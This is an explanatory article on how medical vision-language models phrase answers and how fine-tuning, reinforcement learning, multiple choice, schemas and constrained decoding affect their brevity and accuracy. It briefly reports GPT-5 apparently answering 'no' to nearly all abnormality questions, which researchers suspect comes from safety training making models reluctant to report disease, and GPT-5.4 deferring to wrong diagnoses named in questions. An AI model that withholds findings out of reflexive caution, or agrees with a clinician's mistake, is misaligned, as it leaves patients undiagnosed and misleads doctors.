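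A single answer can mislead even an expert reader through anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first suggestion, and automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output without checking it properly. A doctor who reads "Yes, right lower lobe pneumonia" may stop looking for the blood clot that is really causing the patient's symptoms.

Friedman and colleagues' experiment shows how strong this effect can be outside medicine. When the AI was right, participants judged its answer correctly an estimated 71% to 81% of the time. When it was wrong, they accepted its answer 46% to 75% of the time, depending on the answer's length. Their only task was to check the AI, and most regularly did analytical work in their jobs.

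The ophthalmologists in the study by Sharma and colleagues noticed the same tendency in themselves. One left in the AI's advice that patients could wash their hair after a week because it was "not completely wrong", although he would normally have told them to wait two weeks. Another said that the AI's answers "can manipulate our thinking". These comments come from a group of nine doctors, so they show that the problem exists but not how common it is.

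Confident wording probably makes it worse. Peiqi Wang, who led the research on certainty phrases, told MIT News that models often use words like "certainly", which does not encourage people to check their statements. Checking a VLM's diagnosis against the findings in its text may not help much, because fabricated findings usually fit the diagnosis, so the doctor has to look at the image again.

A list might reduce anchoring by keeping other diseases in view. It could also make the doctor anchor on whichever disease comes first, or wrongly assume that anything not on the list is ruled out. No trial appears to have compared a confident wrong diagnosis from a VLM with a list that included the right one. Wu and colleagues discuss automation bias as a danger but did not test for it, and the physicians in their study often had the opposite problem of not using good advice.

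### Matching the answer to the task

Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, argue that triage, detection and differential diagnosis each need their own threshold and their own way of handling uncertainty. The table shows useful answers to four requests about the same invented chest X-ray.

| Request | Useful answer |
|---|---|
| How soon should a radiologist read this? | "Within hours." |
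| Does it show pneumonia? | "Probably, about 75%." |
| What could explain this opacity? | "Pneumonia is most likely, then hemorrhage, then a tumor. Repeat the X-ray in six to eight weeks to check that it has cleared." |
| Write a full report. | All relevant findings, followed by a conclusion of one or two sentences. |

For triage, the output should be a level of urgency, because the decision is which image to read first. A list of diagnoses only slows this down. Too many alerts do too. The American College of Radiology groups urgent findings by whether the doctor needs to know within minutes, hours or days. McCoubrie cites a study in which 46% of emergency reports contained a finding in one of these groups. If software flagged every such finding, doctors would get alerts for nearly half of emergency reports and might start to ignore the alerts.

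A question about one disease needs a verdict and some indication of its certainty. Britain's Royal College of Radiologists set a standard in 2018 that every report should answer the clinical question. An unrequested list of other diseases doesn't do that, although the model should still mention anything dangerous it detects. If the model can't determine whether the disease is present, it should report that and preferably name the test that would settle the question.

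It is still an open question when a report should list several diagnoses. The same British standard requires a likely diagnosis for every abnormality and allows a differential. Emergency physicians in the seven-center survey similarly preferred concise reports that answered the question, recommended a next step, and either were definitive or included a differential diagnosis. The next step should be specific. *Development and Assessment of an Information Technology Intervention to Improve the Clarity* gives the example of a probable pneumonia with a recommendation for another chest X-ray in six to eight weeks, and rates this example as complete and free of ambiguity, conditions and alternatives.

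A full report has to be longer, since several doctors may use it for different purposes. It should include important normal findings. In a survey McCoubrie cites, half of the doctors who order scans believed that if a report didn't mention a feature, the radiologist might not have looked at it. Doctors also disliked reports as brief as "No abnormal findings", particularly after a complex scan. The details can go in the body, as long as the conclusion contains every finding the doctor has to act on.

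## Does medical fine-tuning make answers shorter and more accurate?

Medical fine-tuning makes answers shorter when the training examples are short, and it usually makes them more accurate on images and questions like those in training. Its effect on whether a model commits to an answer is less predictable, as some medical models do so more often than their general-purpose counterparts and others less often. Models also learn to be brief much more easily than they learn to read images, so a fine-tuned model can write as concisely as a radiologist long before it is as accurate.

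### How supervised fine-tuning works

The usual method, supervised fine-tuning, continues training an existing VLM on examples that each contain an image, a question and a target answer. One example might pair a chest X-ray with the question "Does this radiograph show pneumonia?" and the target "Yes". As in instruction tuning, training raises the probability the model assigns to each token of the target.

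Shah and Cuayáhuitl (2026), in *Systematic Analysis of Vision–Language Models for Medical Visual Question Answering*, fine-tuned three small general-purpose models on CT, MRI and X-ray questions. For one of them, a chat model called MiniCPM-V-2, the loss for a single example is, in simpler notation,

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{|A|} \sum_{t \in A} \log P(y_t \mid v, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

$v$ stands for the image vectors, $y_t$ is the $t$-th token of the conversation, and $A$ is the set of the answer's token positions. The question influences the answer because it comes first, but the loss leaves out its tokens, so the model does not learn to write questions. The target normally includes the token that ends the reply.

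Updating billions of parameters takes a lot of computer memory, so many projects use low-rank adaptation (LoRA). This method leaves a table of weights $W$ as it is and adds the product of two much thinner tables:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds 16.8 million numbers. With a rank $r$ of 8, $B$ has 8 columns and $A$ has 8 rows, so together they hold 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many. Training changes only $A$ and $B$, and the constant $\alpha$ scales their effect. Shah and Cuayáhuitl used a rank of 8 and added $A$ and $B$ only to the language model, so fine-tuning did not change the vectors that MiniCPM's vision encoder produced.

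### Why models learn to be brief first

Suppose a model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.3 as its first token. It usually goes on to explain, so the end token has a probability of only 0.05 after "Yes". The table shows the loss for an X-ray showing pneumonia, with the target "Yes", at three stages of a hypothetical training run.

| Stage | Probability of "Yes" | Probability of stopping after it | Loss |
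|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.30 | 0.05 | 2.10 |
| Writes one word, but guesses | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.35 |
| Writes one word and recognizes pneumonia | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.06 |

About 86% of the drop in loss comes from the model learning to write one word and stop, which requires no information from the image. The model can learn this format from every short example, whereas the signs of pneumonia vary from patient to patient.

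Fine-tuning probably made a large change to how MiniCPM worded its answers. Shah and Cuayáhuitl measured exact match, the share of answers identical to the reference apart from capitals and spacing. It rose from 0% to 80.0% on CT, 68.5% on MRI and 59.7% on X-rays. Before fine-tuning, the model already scored 58% to 71% on a looser measure of meaning, so the 0% does not mean that every answer was wrong. Some of the gain in exact match therefore came from writing only the expected words.

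The other two models, ViLT and BLIP, gave short answers even before fine-tuning, yet their exact-match scores still rose from 17–25% to 71–83%. Shorter answers can't explain those gains, but factors other than better image reading might. Before fine-tuning, ViLT could choose only from a list of answers to questions about everyday photographs. The same medical image could also appear in both training and testing with different questions, so the models may have memorized some images.

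A model fine-tuned on long answers learns to write long answers in the same way, so medical fine-tuning doesn't necessarily make answers shorter. MedGemma, for example, wrote very long chest X-ray reports in the study by Lim and colleagues.

Brevity may also depend on how closely a question resembles the training questions. *RadImageNet-VQA* (Butsanets, Corbière et al., 2026) used templates such as "Is there evidence of [disease] in this image?" to build 7.5 million training examples from 750,000 CT and MRI images. The researchers fine-tuned three VLMs on these and some smaller collections, then asked them new kinds of question about three scans. When asked about possible complications of an abnormality in an abdominal scan, two of the models wrote numbered lists and ended by advising readers to consult a healthcare professional. But when asked to explain what was abnormal in a shoulder scan,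 all three replied with two or three words, such as "soft tissue fluid". Three scans are only an illustration, but the replies suggest that the models had learned to answer certain questions briefly without losing their older, longer style.

### When form and accuracy improve at different rates

Holland, Taylor and colleagues (2025) describe RetinaVLM in *Specialized curricula for training vision language models in retinal image analysis*. They built the model to assess retinal scans for age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness in older people. They trained only the connector between its vision encoder and language model, in two steps that had very different effects.

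The first step used 408,545 questions and answers, which a language model wrote from tables of data on 41,926 scans. Most were about whether a particular sign was present. The second step used 71,165 questions and answers drawn from detailed reports that two ophthalmologists wrote about 330 scans. These linked the signs to the stage of the disease and to how urgently the patient needed referral.

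Holland and colleagues then asked for a report on each of 276 new scans, with each report ending by naming one of six disease stages. They scored the stages using a form of F1 that here amounts to the share of scans staged correctly.

| Who staged the scans | F1 |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 0.29 |
| RetinaVLM after the first step | 0.33 |
| RetinaVLM after both steps | 0.63 |
| Junior ophthalmologists | 0.78 |

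After the first step, many of RetinaVLM's reports did not end in one of the six stages. After the second, all of them did, but more than a third of those stages were wrong. The second step used less than 1% as many scans as the first, so the content of the examples mattered more than the number of scans.

Two senior ophthalmologists also rated 84 reports without knowing who or what had written them. The table shows how many of each author's 28 reports they judged correct, complete and concise.

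| Author | Correct | Complete | Concise |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| RetinaVLM after both steps | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Junior ophthalmologists | 25 | 24 | 22 |

ChatGPT-4o tended to write very long reports even when prompted to shorten them, and it repeatedly described fluid under the retina that was not there. The gap would probably be smaller with a newer model. Still, this comparison is the most direct evidence that fine-tuning can make medical answers both more concise and more accurate, as judged by specialists.

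Testing models on documents makes it easier to separate how they word an answer from how well they read. *RAPTOR+* (Abioye, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tested VLMs on synthetic versions of the forms doctors use to refer patients with suspected bowel cancer. Each model had to copy the value in each field and draw a box around the part of the form that supported it. The researchers used 176 forms for training and 47 for testing.

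They judged a box by its intersection over union (IoU):

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{area that both boxes cover}}{\text{area that at least one box covers}}$$

If the model's box is the right size but sits 40% of its width too far to the right, it overlaps the correct box by 0.6 of a box's area, and the two together cover 1.4 times that area, so the IoU is 0.43. That would fail the strict test, which requires an IoU above 0.5 as well as the correct value.

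Fine-tuning raised the reading accuracy of Qwen3-VL-8B, a general-purpose model, from 88.4% to 96.1%. The share of fields that passed the strict test, which requires both a correct reading and an accurate box around the evidence, rose from 6.2% to 60.6%. Among correctly read fields, the share with an accurate box rose from 7% to 63%. That change alone would have raised the strict score to about 56%, so nearly all of the gain in that score came from learning to mark the evidence in the required way.

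Models without this training could read just as well and still fail the strict test. Claude Opus 4.6 read 95.2% of the fields correctly, but only 0.2% passed. Drawing an accurate box also requires finding the right place on the page, so the test doesn't measure presentation alone. Still, the case shows that 176 examples can teach a model to present its answers in a new way when it can already read the material. Most general-purpose models don't read medical images nearly that well.

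### Does fine-tuning make models commit?

The effects of medical fine-tuning differed between the matched pairs of models that McLaughlin and colleagues tested. In free replies, LLaVA-Med committed to an answer far more often than LLaVA, but MedGemma did so less often than Gemma. With one-word answers, LLaVA-Med was no more accurate than LLaVA, while MedGemma was clearly more accurate than Gemma.

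Fine-tuning on yes/no examples has a more consistent effect. Butsanets and colleagues showed several models CT and MRI images, 71.9% of them abnormal, and asked whether each image was abnormal. GPT-5 was right 27.5% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 17.8%. A model that always answered "no" would score 28.1%, so GPT-5 probably answered "no" to almost everything. The researchers suspect that safety training makes such models reluctant to report abnormalities. Gemini scored lower than it would have by always giving the same answer, perhaps because the scoring program searched for "yes" or "no" and many of Gemini's replies contained neither.

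Butsanets and colleagues fine-tuned three models, which answered 86% to 88% of these questions correctly. Always answering "yes" would score 71.9%, so the models did not just learn to give the more common answer.

On questions about particular diseases, however, some of the apparent progress came from answering "yes" more often. The accuracy of Lingshu-7B, a medical VLM, rose from 57.0% to 84.3% on questions whose correct answer was "yes" but fell from 78.8% to 65.3% when it was "no". Its average over the two groups rose by only 7 points. A hospital that tested such a model only on patients with the disease would see a 27-point gain and miss the extra false alarms.

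### Does fine-tuning make models read images better?

The effect of medical fine-tuning on accuracy is clearest in models that write no text, because shorter or firmer wording can't raise their scores. In *Can Common VLMs Rival Medical VLMs?*, Zhong, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested encoders such as CLIP, which can score how well an image matches the name of a disease. They measured how often a diseased image scored higher than a healthy one, which would happen 50% of the time by chance.

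On chest X-rays, the original CLIP, a general-purpose encoder, scored 54%. Training a linear probe on its vectors raised this to 77%, so the encoder already extracted useful information about disease. Adapting the encoder itself with LoRA raised the score to 86%, so medical training made it extract more. MedCLIP, a medical encoder, started at 48% and reached 90% with LoRA.

Zhong and colleagues also compared LLaVA with LLaVA-Med on four sets of medical questions. The table gives the percentage of yes/no questions that each model answered correctly, before and after the more effective of two kinds of fine-tuning.

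| Collection | LLaVA before | LLaVA after | LLaVA-Med before | LLaVA-Med after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-RAD (radiology) | 52.6 | 67.3 | 62.2 | 74.9 |
| SLAKE (radiology) | 63.9 | 87.0 | 57.7 | 86.5 |
| PathVQA (pathology) | 54.7 | 91.4 | 57.4 | 92.3 |
| FairVLMed (eye images) | 45.4 | 84.2 | 64.7 | 84.6 |

The study concludes that general-purpose models match or surpass medical ones after light fine-tuning. That is true when a fine-tuned LLaVA is compared with an unmodified LLaVA-Med, which it beats on all four collections. When both are fine-tuned the same way, they score within a point of each other on three collections, and LLaVA-Med is almost 8 points ahead on VQA-RAD. Earlier medical training therefore helps in some cases, but training on the task itself matters more. The study did not measure answer length or count unclear replies, so some of LLaVA's gain may come from giving a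 plain yes or no.

Butsanets and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with Lingshu-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which have the same design but different training. Lingshu had already learned from medical data, yet after fine-tuning the two averaged 79.9% and 78.9%. Qwen's results by type of question show how much of the gain was in form:

| Question | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Name the body part, in free text | 37.5 | 99.3 |
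| Name the body part, from a list of options | 80.5 | 98.5 |
| Name the disease, in free text | 9.8 | 39.2 |
| Name the disease, from a list of options | 30.1 | 53.4 |

Before fine-tuning, Qwen picked the right body part from a list about 80% of the time but named it correctly in free text less than half as often. Much of the 62-point gain in free text therefore probably came from learning the wording of the expected answers. Untuned models sometimes named a single organ, such as the bladder, when the expected answer was "abdomen". The gain in choosing a disease from a list is better evidence of improved image reading, because the answer format was the same before and after fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model still got the disease wrong in 61% of its free-text answers.

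Butsanets and colleagues trained versions of LLaVA-OneVision, a general-purpose VLM, with either an ordinary encoder, SigLIP, or MedSigLIP, the medical version Google developed alongside MedGemma. The versions with SigLIP scored higher on these questions, possibly because what MedSigLIP had learned from X-rays and textbook images did not transfer well to CT and MRI. Medical training did help MedGemma in another comparison. Among the models that had not trained on these questions, MedGemma was the best at naming diseases in free text, scoring 30.6% to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 21.1%.

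### Training on a hospital's archive

Most of these experiments used public collections, which are small or narrow compared with a hospital's records. In *A frontier machine intelligence for human neuroimaging*, Zhao, Rao and colleagues (2026) instead trained Neuro-VL, a model for brain and head scans, on 911,506 MRI and CT examinations from the University of Michigan's health system, each with a radiologist's report.

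They trained the encoder to match each examination with a summary of its report and with single sentences from that summary. A sentence that describes one finding helps the encoder learn to represent that finding, which a caption like "brain MRI" would not. They then fine-tuned the whole model, including its 8-billion-parameter language model, on 740,000 questions and answers that GPT-5 models wrote from the reports.

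The first versions learned to answer directly. Specialists who tried them found that the answers changed with the wording of the question or options, and the researchers worried that the models were learning from the language instead of the scans. They rewrote the training targets so that the model lists the scans it has received, describes and interprets the findings, and then answers. This lowered the training loss and improved performance on data from other hospitals. The lower loss is weak evidence by itself, since longer targets may contain more predictable words, but the better results on outside data suggest a real benefit.

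On 31,975 closed questions, Neuro-VL outscored GPT-5.4 by an average of 15.9 percentage points and Gemma 4 by 16.9. It beat both on 16 of the 17 combinations of task and data. It outscored the medical models MedGemma-1.5 and LLaVA-Med-1.5 by even more, so a medical model can be weaker than a general-purpose one outside the areas it trained on. OpenAI has released stronger models since GPT-5.4. All these tests used past examinations, so the results don't show how Neuro-VL would perform in daily practice.

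Zhao and colleagues also trained Neuro-VL to correct false assumptions in questions. They created the training examples by pairing questions written for one patient's report with another patient's scan. They then tested the model on 320 normal examinations. The table shows how often each model avoided reporting a serious abnormality.

| Request | Neuro-VL | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 96.1% | 87.7% |
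| Assumes a disease is present | 95.6% | 64.1% |
| Assumes a disease and its location | 97.3% | 51.4% |

Results were similar for brain scans that did show a tumor or a stroke. GPT-5.4's interpretation was compatible with the correct diagnosis 99.6% of the time when the question named that diagnosis, but only 44.5% of the time when the question named a wrong one. Neuro-VL's rate fell only from 95.1% to 90.2%. Fine-tuning can therefore make a model less likely to agree with a mistaken doctor, provided the training examples include such mistakes.

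The final answers in the published examples are mostly short. Asked whether a patient has a shunt (a tube that drains fluid from the brain), Neuro-VL answers "Yes" and gives the tube's position in the same sentence. It still sometimes leaves a diagnosis open. One sample report states that a lesion may be a tumor or an effect of earlier treatment, as a radiologist reasonably could. According to the reasoning that precedes the report, earlier scans would be needed to tell the two apart.

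### Rewarding correct answers

Reinforcement learning doesn't require the model to copy a target answer. The model writes several replies to the same question, a program scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. In a common version called group relative policy optimization, the adjustment for reply $i$ depends on its advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{average reward of the group}}{\text{standard deviation of the group's rewards}}$$

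Replies that score above the group's average become more likely, and those below it become less likely.

*RARL* (Pham and Ngo, 2025) used this method to train Qwen2-VL-2B, a small general-purpose model, on 716 medical examples. A reply could earn up to 1 point for a correct answer and 1 point for putting its reasoning and its answer in separate marked sections. To discourage trivial replies, the scoring also added 0.001 points per token, up to 1 point. A later version added a reward for sound reasoning.

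Suppose the model writes four correct, properly formatted replies, two 400 tokens long and two 50 tokens long. The long replies score 2.4 points and the short ones 2.05. The average is 2.225 and the standard deviation is 0.175, so the long replies have an advantage of +1 and the short ones −1. Training would make the short, correct replies less likely. The length reward is small, but dividing by the standard deviation magnifies it whenever the replies are equally correct.

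This reward encourages longer reasoning but not shorter final answers. Pham and Ngo did not publish reply lengths, so it is unclear how much longer the replies became. In one of their examples, from before they added the reasoning reward, the right answer was "pneumonia" and the model's final answer was "pneumonia, lung cancer and other lung diseases". For open questions, the accuracy reward measured similarity to the reference, so a list that included the right disease could earn partial credit.

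The table compares supervised fine-tuning with the two versions of reinforcement learning. Each score is the percentage of final answers that GPT-4o mini judged correct. The second version of reinforcement learning also used a wider range of prompts in training.

| Test questions | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning | With reasoning reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same source as the training examples | 64.9 | 61.5 | 64.9 |
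| SLAKE | 43.1 | 51.6 | 56.4 |
| VQA-RAD | 26.2 | 43.9 | 45.7 |
| PathVQA | 9.1 | 24.3 | 25.3 |

On familiar questions, reinforcement learning had no clear advantage over training the model to copy target answers, but it did much better on the other collections. This suggests that copying tied the model more closely to its training examples. The written reasoning may also have helped. When the prompt no longer asked for it, human-rated accuracy on the familiar questions fell from 65.5% to 60.8%, although a difference of that size on 150 questions could be due to chance.

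Reinforcement learning doesn't always lengthen replies, either. MedVLM-R1, whose replies averaged only two tokens in Kale and Bajwa's tests, also learned this way.

### Side effects

A model trained on narrow templates can respond to the words of a question and ignore the image. Butsanets and colleagues showed their fine-tuned models an abdominal scan and asked them to identify the liver "in this shoulder image". Lingshu answered "supraspinatus", which is a shoulder muscle. It also gave specific, unhedged but conflicting answers about a spine scan. Its report described a slipped disc in the neck, but its reply to another question placed the disc in the lower back.

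Medical training may also make a model more likely to report disease. Butsanets and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions about diseases and varied how many of the questions offered "no pathology seen" as an option. MedGemma and Lingshu were about 10 points less accurate when every question included that option than when none did, while two general-purpose models improved slightly. Collections of medical images often contain far more disease than doctors see in practice, so a model trained on them could raise many false alarms in a clinic where most patients are healthy.

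Models that choose from a fixed list also can't name a disease that isn't on it. Shah and Cuayáhuitl removed about 1% of ViLT's test questions because the right answers had not appeared in training. A hospital couldn't remove patients whose diseases weren't on the list, and the model would give each of them a wrong answer in the same form as its right ones.

Fine-tuning on short medical answers could also damage a model's ability to hold a conversation or explain itself. Holland and colleagues tried to prevent this by training on varied requests, such as summaries and several questions in a row. To teach Neuro-VL to compare scans over time, Zhao and colleagues used equal numbers of old and new examples, and its performance on single examinations stayed about the same. None of these studies measured everyday conversation before and after medical fine-tuning, so it is unclear how much of that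 ability the models lost.

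## What is gained and lost by restricting the form of the answer?

Restricting the form of an answer makes it short and easy for software to read, and can make it more accurate, but doesn't add to the model's medical knowledge. The strictest forms also prevent a model from naming a disease that isn't among the options given or answering that the image is inconclusive. Providing options raises test scores, partly because it narrows the possible diagnoses.

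The table lists the main kinds of constraint, from weakest to strongest.

| Constraint | How it works | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Request for brevity | The prompt asks for a short answer. | Nothing, since the model can ignore it |
| Multiple choice | The prompt lists options and asks for one of them. | Nothing, though most models usually comply |
| Schema | The prompt specifies named fields and the values each may hold. | Nothing, but software can detect and reject a reply that breaks the rules |
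| Constrained decoding | Software blocks every token that would break the rules. | A reply in the right format, unless it reaches the length limit first |
| Option scoring | The model scores each listed option and writes no text. | One of the listed options, every time |

None of them guarantees that the answer is right.

### Asking for a short answer

*Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (Hakim, 2026) tested 31 language models on 1,485 text problems in mathematics, science, reading comprehension and common sense. On 115 of the problems, small models (up to 10 billion parameters) did better than large ones (70 billion or more). Hakim then used those 115 problems to test the effect of asking three small models and four large ones for brief answers, for example up to 50 words for a mathematics problem.

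| Prompt | Large models right | Small models right | Median length, large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 40.2% | 84.4% | 197 tokens |
| Brief | 66.5% | 81.3% | 78 tokens |
| Answer only | 61.7% | 69.5% | 57 tokens |

The 26-point gain for large models probably overstates the benefit of brevity. Hakim chose these problems because large models did badly on them, and scores on problems chosen this way tend to rise on a second try even if the new prompt is no better. The problems were also only 7.7% of the total, and the study did not test brevity on the rest. If brevity made no difference there, the overall gain would be about 2 points.

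The prompts also differed in more than length. For the multiple-choice problems, the published brief prompt asked for the letter of an option, but the unrestricted one didn't. Replies without a clear choice counted as wrong, so some of the gain may come from replies that were easier to score. On the reading problems, where the unrestricted prompt already asked for only "Yes" or "No", the brief prompt did not narrow the gap between large and small models.

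The one-word instruction that McLaughlin and colleagues used on medical images had similarly mixed effects.

### What multiple-choice scores hide

Multiple-choice tests leave out part of a doctor's job. A doctor reading a chest X-ray has to come up with the possible diagnoses, but the test gives the model a short list that includes the correct one.

*From Small to Large* (2026) measured how much answer options help models on text questions. Twelve models answered 2,576 questions from three medical collections, once with the options and once without. Without the options, accuracy was 31.3 points lower on average. Lucky guesses can't explain the whole drop, because a model that guesses whenever it doesn't know the answer gains at most 25 points on four-option questions. The options probably also reminded models of diagnoses they would not have thought of, or let them rule out wrong answers.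 Part of the drop could come from errors in grading free text, or from questions that make little sense without their options. Models with medical training seemed to depend on the options more than general-purpose models did.

Results on images point the same way. *Performance of multimodal large language models on image‐based surgical anatomy*, which also covered pathology and radiology, reports these percentages of correct answers:

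| Model | Options given | Free answer |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.1 | 84.9 | 67.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 67.7 | 53.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48.4 | 36.5 |
| Grok-4 | 44.1 | 27.0 |

The two columns seem to come from different questions, so some of the gap between them may reflect differences in question difficulty. The models ranked in the same order in both columns.

A system can also do very well with options and badly without them. *Option-Aware Retrieval and Task-Specific VLM Adaptation for Medical VQA* (2026) describes an entry to a competition on medical images. It answered 93.2% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 29.4% for the organizers' untuned baseline. On open questions, it scored 1.25 out of 4 for agreement with the reference answer, below the baseline's 1.59. The developers had trained an adapter specifically for multiple choice, so this doesn't show that such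 training damages open answers, but it does show that a multiple-choice score of 93% is a poor guide to how well a system answers without options.

The answer options can reveal the correct answer. In the same competition, the developers tried a simple lookup that compared the text of each option with the correct answers to similar training cases, and this alone was right on 57.5% of 200 questions. Pokrywka and colleagues found that models scored above chance on Polish specialist exams when they were given only the answer choices, without the question or image.

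High exam scores can also hide how much a model depends on the image. In *Performance of Cloud-Hosted Large Vision-Language Models on the Japanese National Examination*, Murakami, Matsuzawa and colleagues (2026) gave models five-option questions and asked for only the option numbers. GPT-5 scored 93.9% with the images and 88.2% without them. Only 130 of the 800 questions had images, so if the whole difference came from those questions, removing the images lowered GPT-5's score on them by about 35 percentage points.

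The difficulty of a multiple-choice test depends heavily on its wrong options. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *LiveClin*, used one AI agent to write ten-option questions from published case reports and another to criticize the questions. Three weaker models all answered 38.5% of physicians' questions correctly, but only 5.5% of those the two agents produced. Physicians examined 23 questions that the second agent's criticism had made harder. In 10 of them, one reason was that more believable diagnoses had replaced implausible ones. Better wrong options improve the test, but the model still only has to recognize the right diagnosis in a list.

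### Schemas that force a guess

A schema is useful when software has to read the answer. A hospital might want every reply about a chest X-ray in JSON, a common format for structured data, such as `{"finding": "pneumonia", "present": "yes"}`. If the schema allows only "yes" or "no" in the second field, the model has to guess when the film is inconclusive, and a guessed "yes" looks the same in the record as an obvious pneumonia. Adding "indeterminate" as a third value solves this, provided the model uses it for inconclusive films.

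Prompts alone don't ensure that a model follows a schema, so developers often enforce it with constrained decoding. At each step, software sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero, then divides the remaining probabilities by their sum so that they add up to 1 again:

$$P_C(y) = \frac{P(y)}{\sum_{y' \text{ allowed}} P(y')} \quad \text{if } y \text{ is allowed, and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

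The table applies this to two invented X-rays. It shows the probability of each opening token before and after masking, which blocks every token except "Yes" and "No".

| Opening token | X-ray A, before | X-ray A, after | X-ray B, before | X-ray B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.06 | 0.60 |
| No | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| The | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Indeterminate | 0.10 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |

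After masking, the model's answers for the two X-rays look identical. But before masking, the model had put only a tenth of its probability for X-ray B on "Yes" and "No" together, and half on "Indeterminate". If the schema also allowed "Indeterminate", its probability would be 0.83 for X-ray B and 0.17 for X-ray A, so the software would correctly record X-ray B as unclear.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove that masking can't lower the chance of a right answer under certain conditions. Let $Z_t$ be the total probability of the allowed tokens at step $t$ on the way to the right answer, $Y^*$. Then

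$$P_C(Y^*) = \frac{P(Y^*)}{Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_T}$$

No $Z_t$ is larger than 1, so dividing the probability by them can only raise it or leave it unchanged. If X-ray A shows pneumonia, for instance, masking doubles the probability of "Yes". The proof assumes that the prompt and any earlier reasoning stay the same, and that the schema allows the right answer. If the right answer is "Indeterminate" and the schema forbids it, its probability drops to zero. Nguyen and colleagues also count an answer as wrong if software can't extract it, which would include a correct sentence beginning with "The".

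Masking also raises the probability of wrong answers, and it can favor them over the right one because it is applied one token at a time. Suppose the schema allows only two answers, "right pneumonia" and "left effusion". The model gives "right" a probability of 0.6 but would follow it with "pneumonia" only 10% of the time. It gives "left" a probability of 0.4 and would follow it with "effusion" 90% of the time. As a whole answer, "left effusion" is therefore six times as likely as "right pneumonia" (0.36 against 0.06). With masking at each step, however, the model starts with "right" 60% of the time and then has to finish with "pneumonia". *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) explains that this distortion grows as the allowed tokens' share of the probability shrinks.

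A reply can follow every rule of a schema and still be wrong. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) calls this "wrong answer, valid schema" and considers it a particular danger in models with fewer than 3 billion parameters. It is worse than a malformed reply in one respect, because software that catches formatting errors, such as a missing bracket, will not detect that the model missed a pneumothorax.

### Reasoning first or answering at once

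A model generates text from left to right, so its reasoning can influence its answer only if the reasoning comes first. If a schema puts the diagnosis field before the reasoning field, the model generates a diagnosis and then a justification for it.

Researchers disagree about whether strict formats also harm reasoning. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) reports that a well-known 2024 study found they did, with stricter formats doing more harm, but that a 2026 causal analysis found no effect in 43 of 48 scenarios. *The Format Tax* (2026) helps explain the disagreement. Asking for structured output made every open model it tested worse at reasoning and writing, but recent closed models were mostly unaffected. Nearly all the harm came from the request in the prompt, and blocking tokens that would break the format added little.

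Nguyen and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with open models on a simple puzzle, joining the last letters of four names. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when models reasoned inside a JSON field and when they reasoned freely and the result was converted to JSON afterwards. "Masked" means that software blocked tokens that broke the format and answers that weren't exactly four letters long.

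| Model | Reasoning inside JSON, masked | Free reasoning, then JSON, unmasked | Free reasoning, then JSON, masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 45.4 | 67.3 | 68.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 41.9 | 60.3 | 61.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.4 | 72.1 | 73.5 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 69.1 | 68.6 | 71.3 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 71.6 | 87.7 | 88.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 77.0 | 89.6 | 91.6 |

When the reasoning was kept the same, masking added 1 to 3 points. Five of the six models did better when they reasoned freely than when they reasoned inside JSON, often by a wide margin. But a larger model, Qwen3-32B, converted the free responses to JSON and may have corrected some mistakes. Results for reasoning inside JSON also varied greatly with the wording of the prompt.

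Very small models can benefit most from drafting freely before answering in a strict format. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* reports that drafting first raised a 1-billion-parameter model's score on school mathematics from 15.2% to 39.0%. Large models also did better with brief reasoning than with none in Hakim's experiment.

Reasoning before answering seems to help less in medicine. *The Value of System 1 Models in Medicine* (2026) compared models that answer at once with the models they were built from, which reasoned first. The models that answer at once were 3 to 5 percentage points less accurate and 11 to 76 times faster. Reasoning can't make up for misreading an image, although Neuro-VL, the brain-scan model, did better on other hospitals' data after its developers trained it to describe the findings before answering.

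Software can let the model reason at length before it answers, then show the clinician only the final field. The clinician gets a short answer, but waits longer for it than if the model had answered immediately.

### Scoring the options without writing

The strictest constraint is to have the model generate no text at all. The simplest way to do this works with an ordinary VLM. The prompt labels the options A, B, C and D, and software reads the probability the model gives each letter as its first token. As in constrained decoding, the software discards all other tokens and rescales the four probabilities to sum to 1. Letters work better than names because names can start with the same token, as "MR Safe" and "MR Unsafe" do.

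A decision model is built for this purpose, with a decision head that scores the options directly. Developers often call these "System 1" models, after the psychological distinction between fast, intuitive thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. Decision models became popular in the fall of 2026.

Erickson and Salehi (2026), in *Zero-shot evaluation of open vision-language models as System 1 decision models*, compared Qwen3.8-27B, tested by reading its option letters, with Clef, a decision model fine-tuned from it. Both always chose an allowed option, but often a useless one. When asked about 18 findings on chest CT scans, Qwen answered "yes" 88% of the time, although the findings were present in only 17% of cases on average. Clef answered "yes" 19% of the time. Clef erred the other way on chest X-rays showing tubes and lines, where it almost always answered "no" and never answered "yes"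 for the five rarest labels. When grading motion blur on brain scans, both models rated at least 99% of scans "none or minimal", although 70% had moderate or severe blur.

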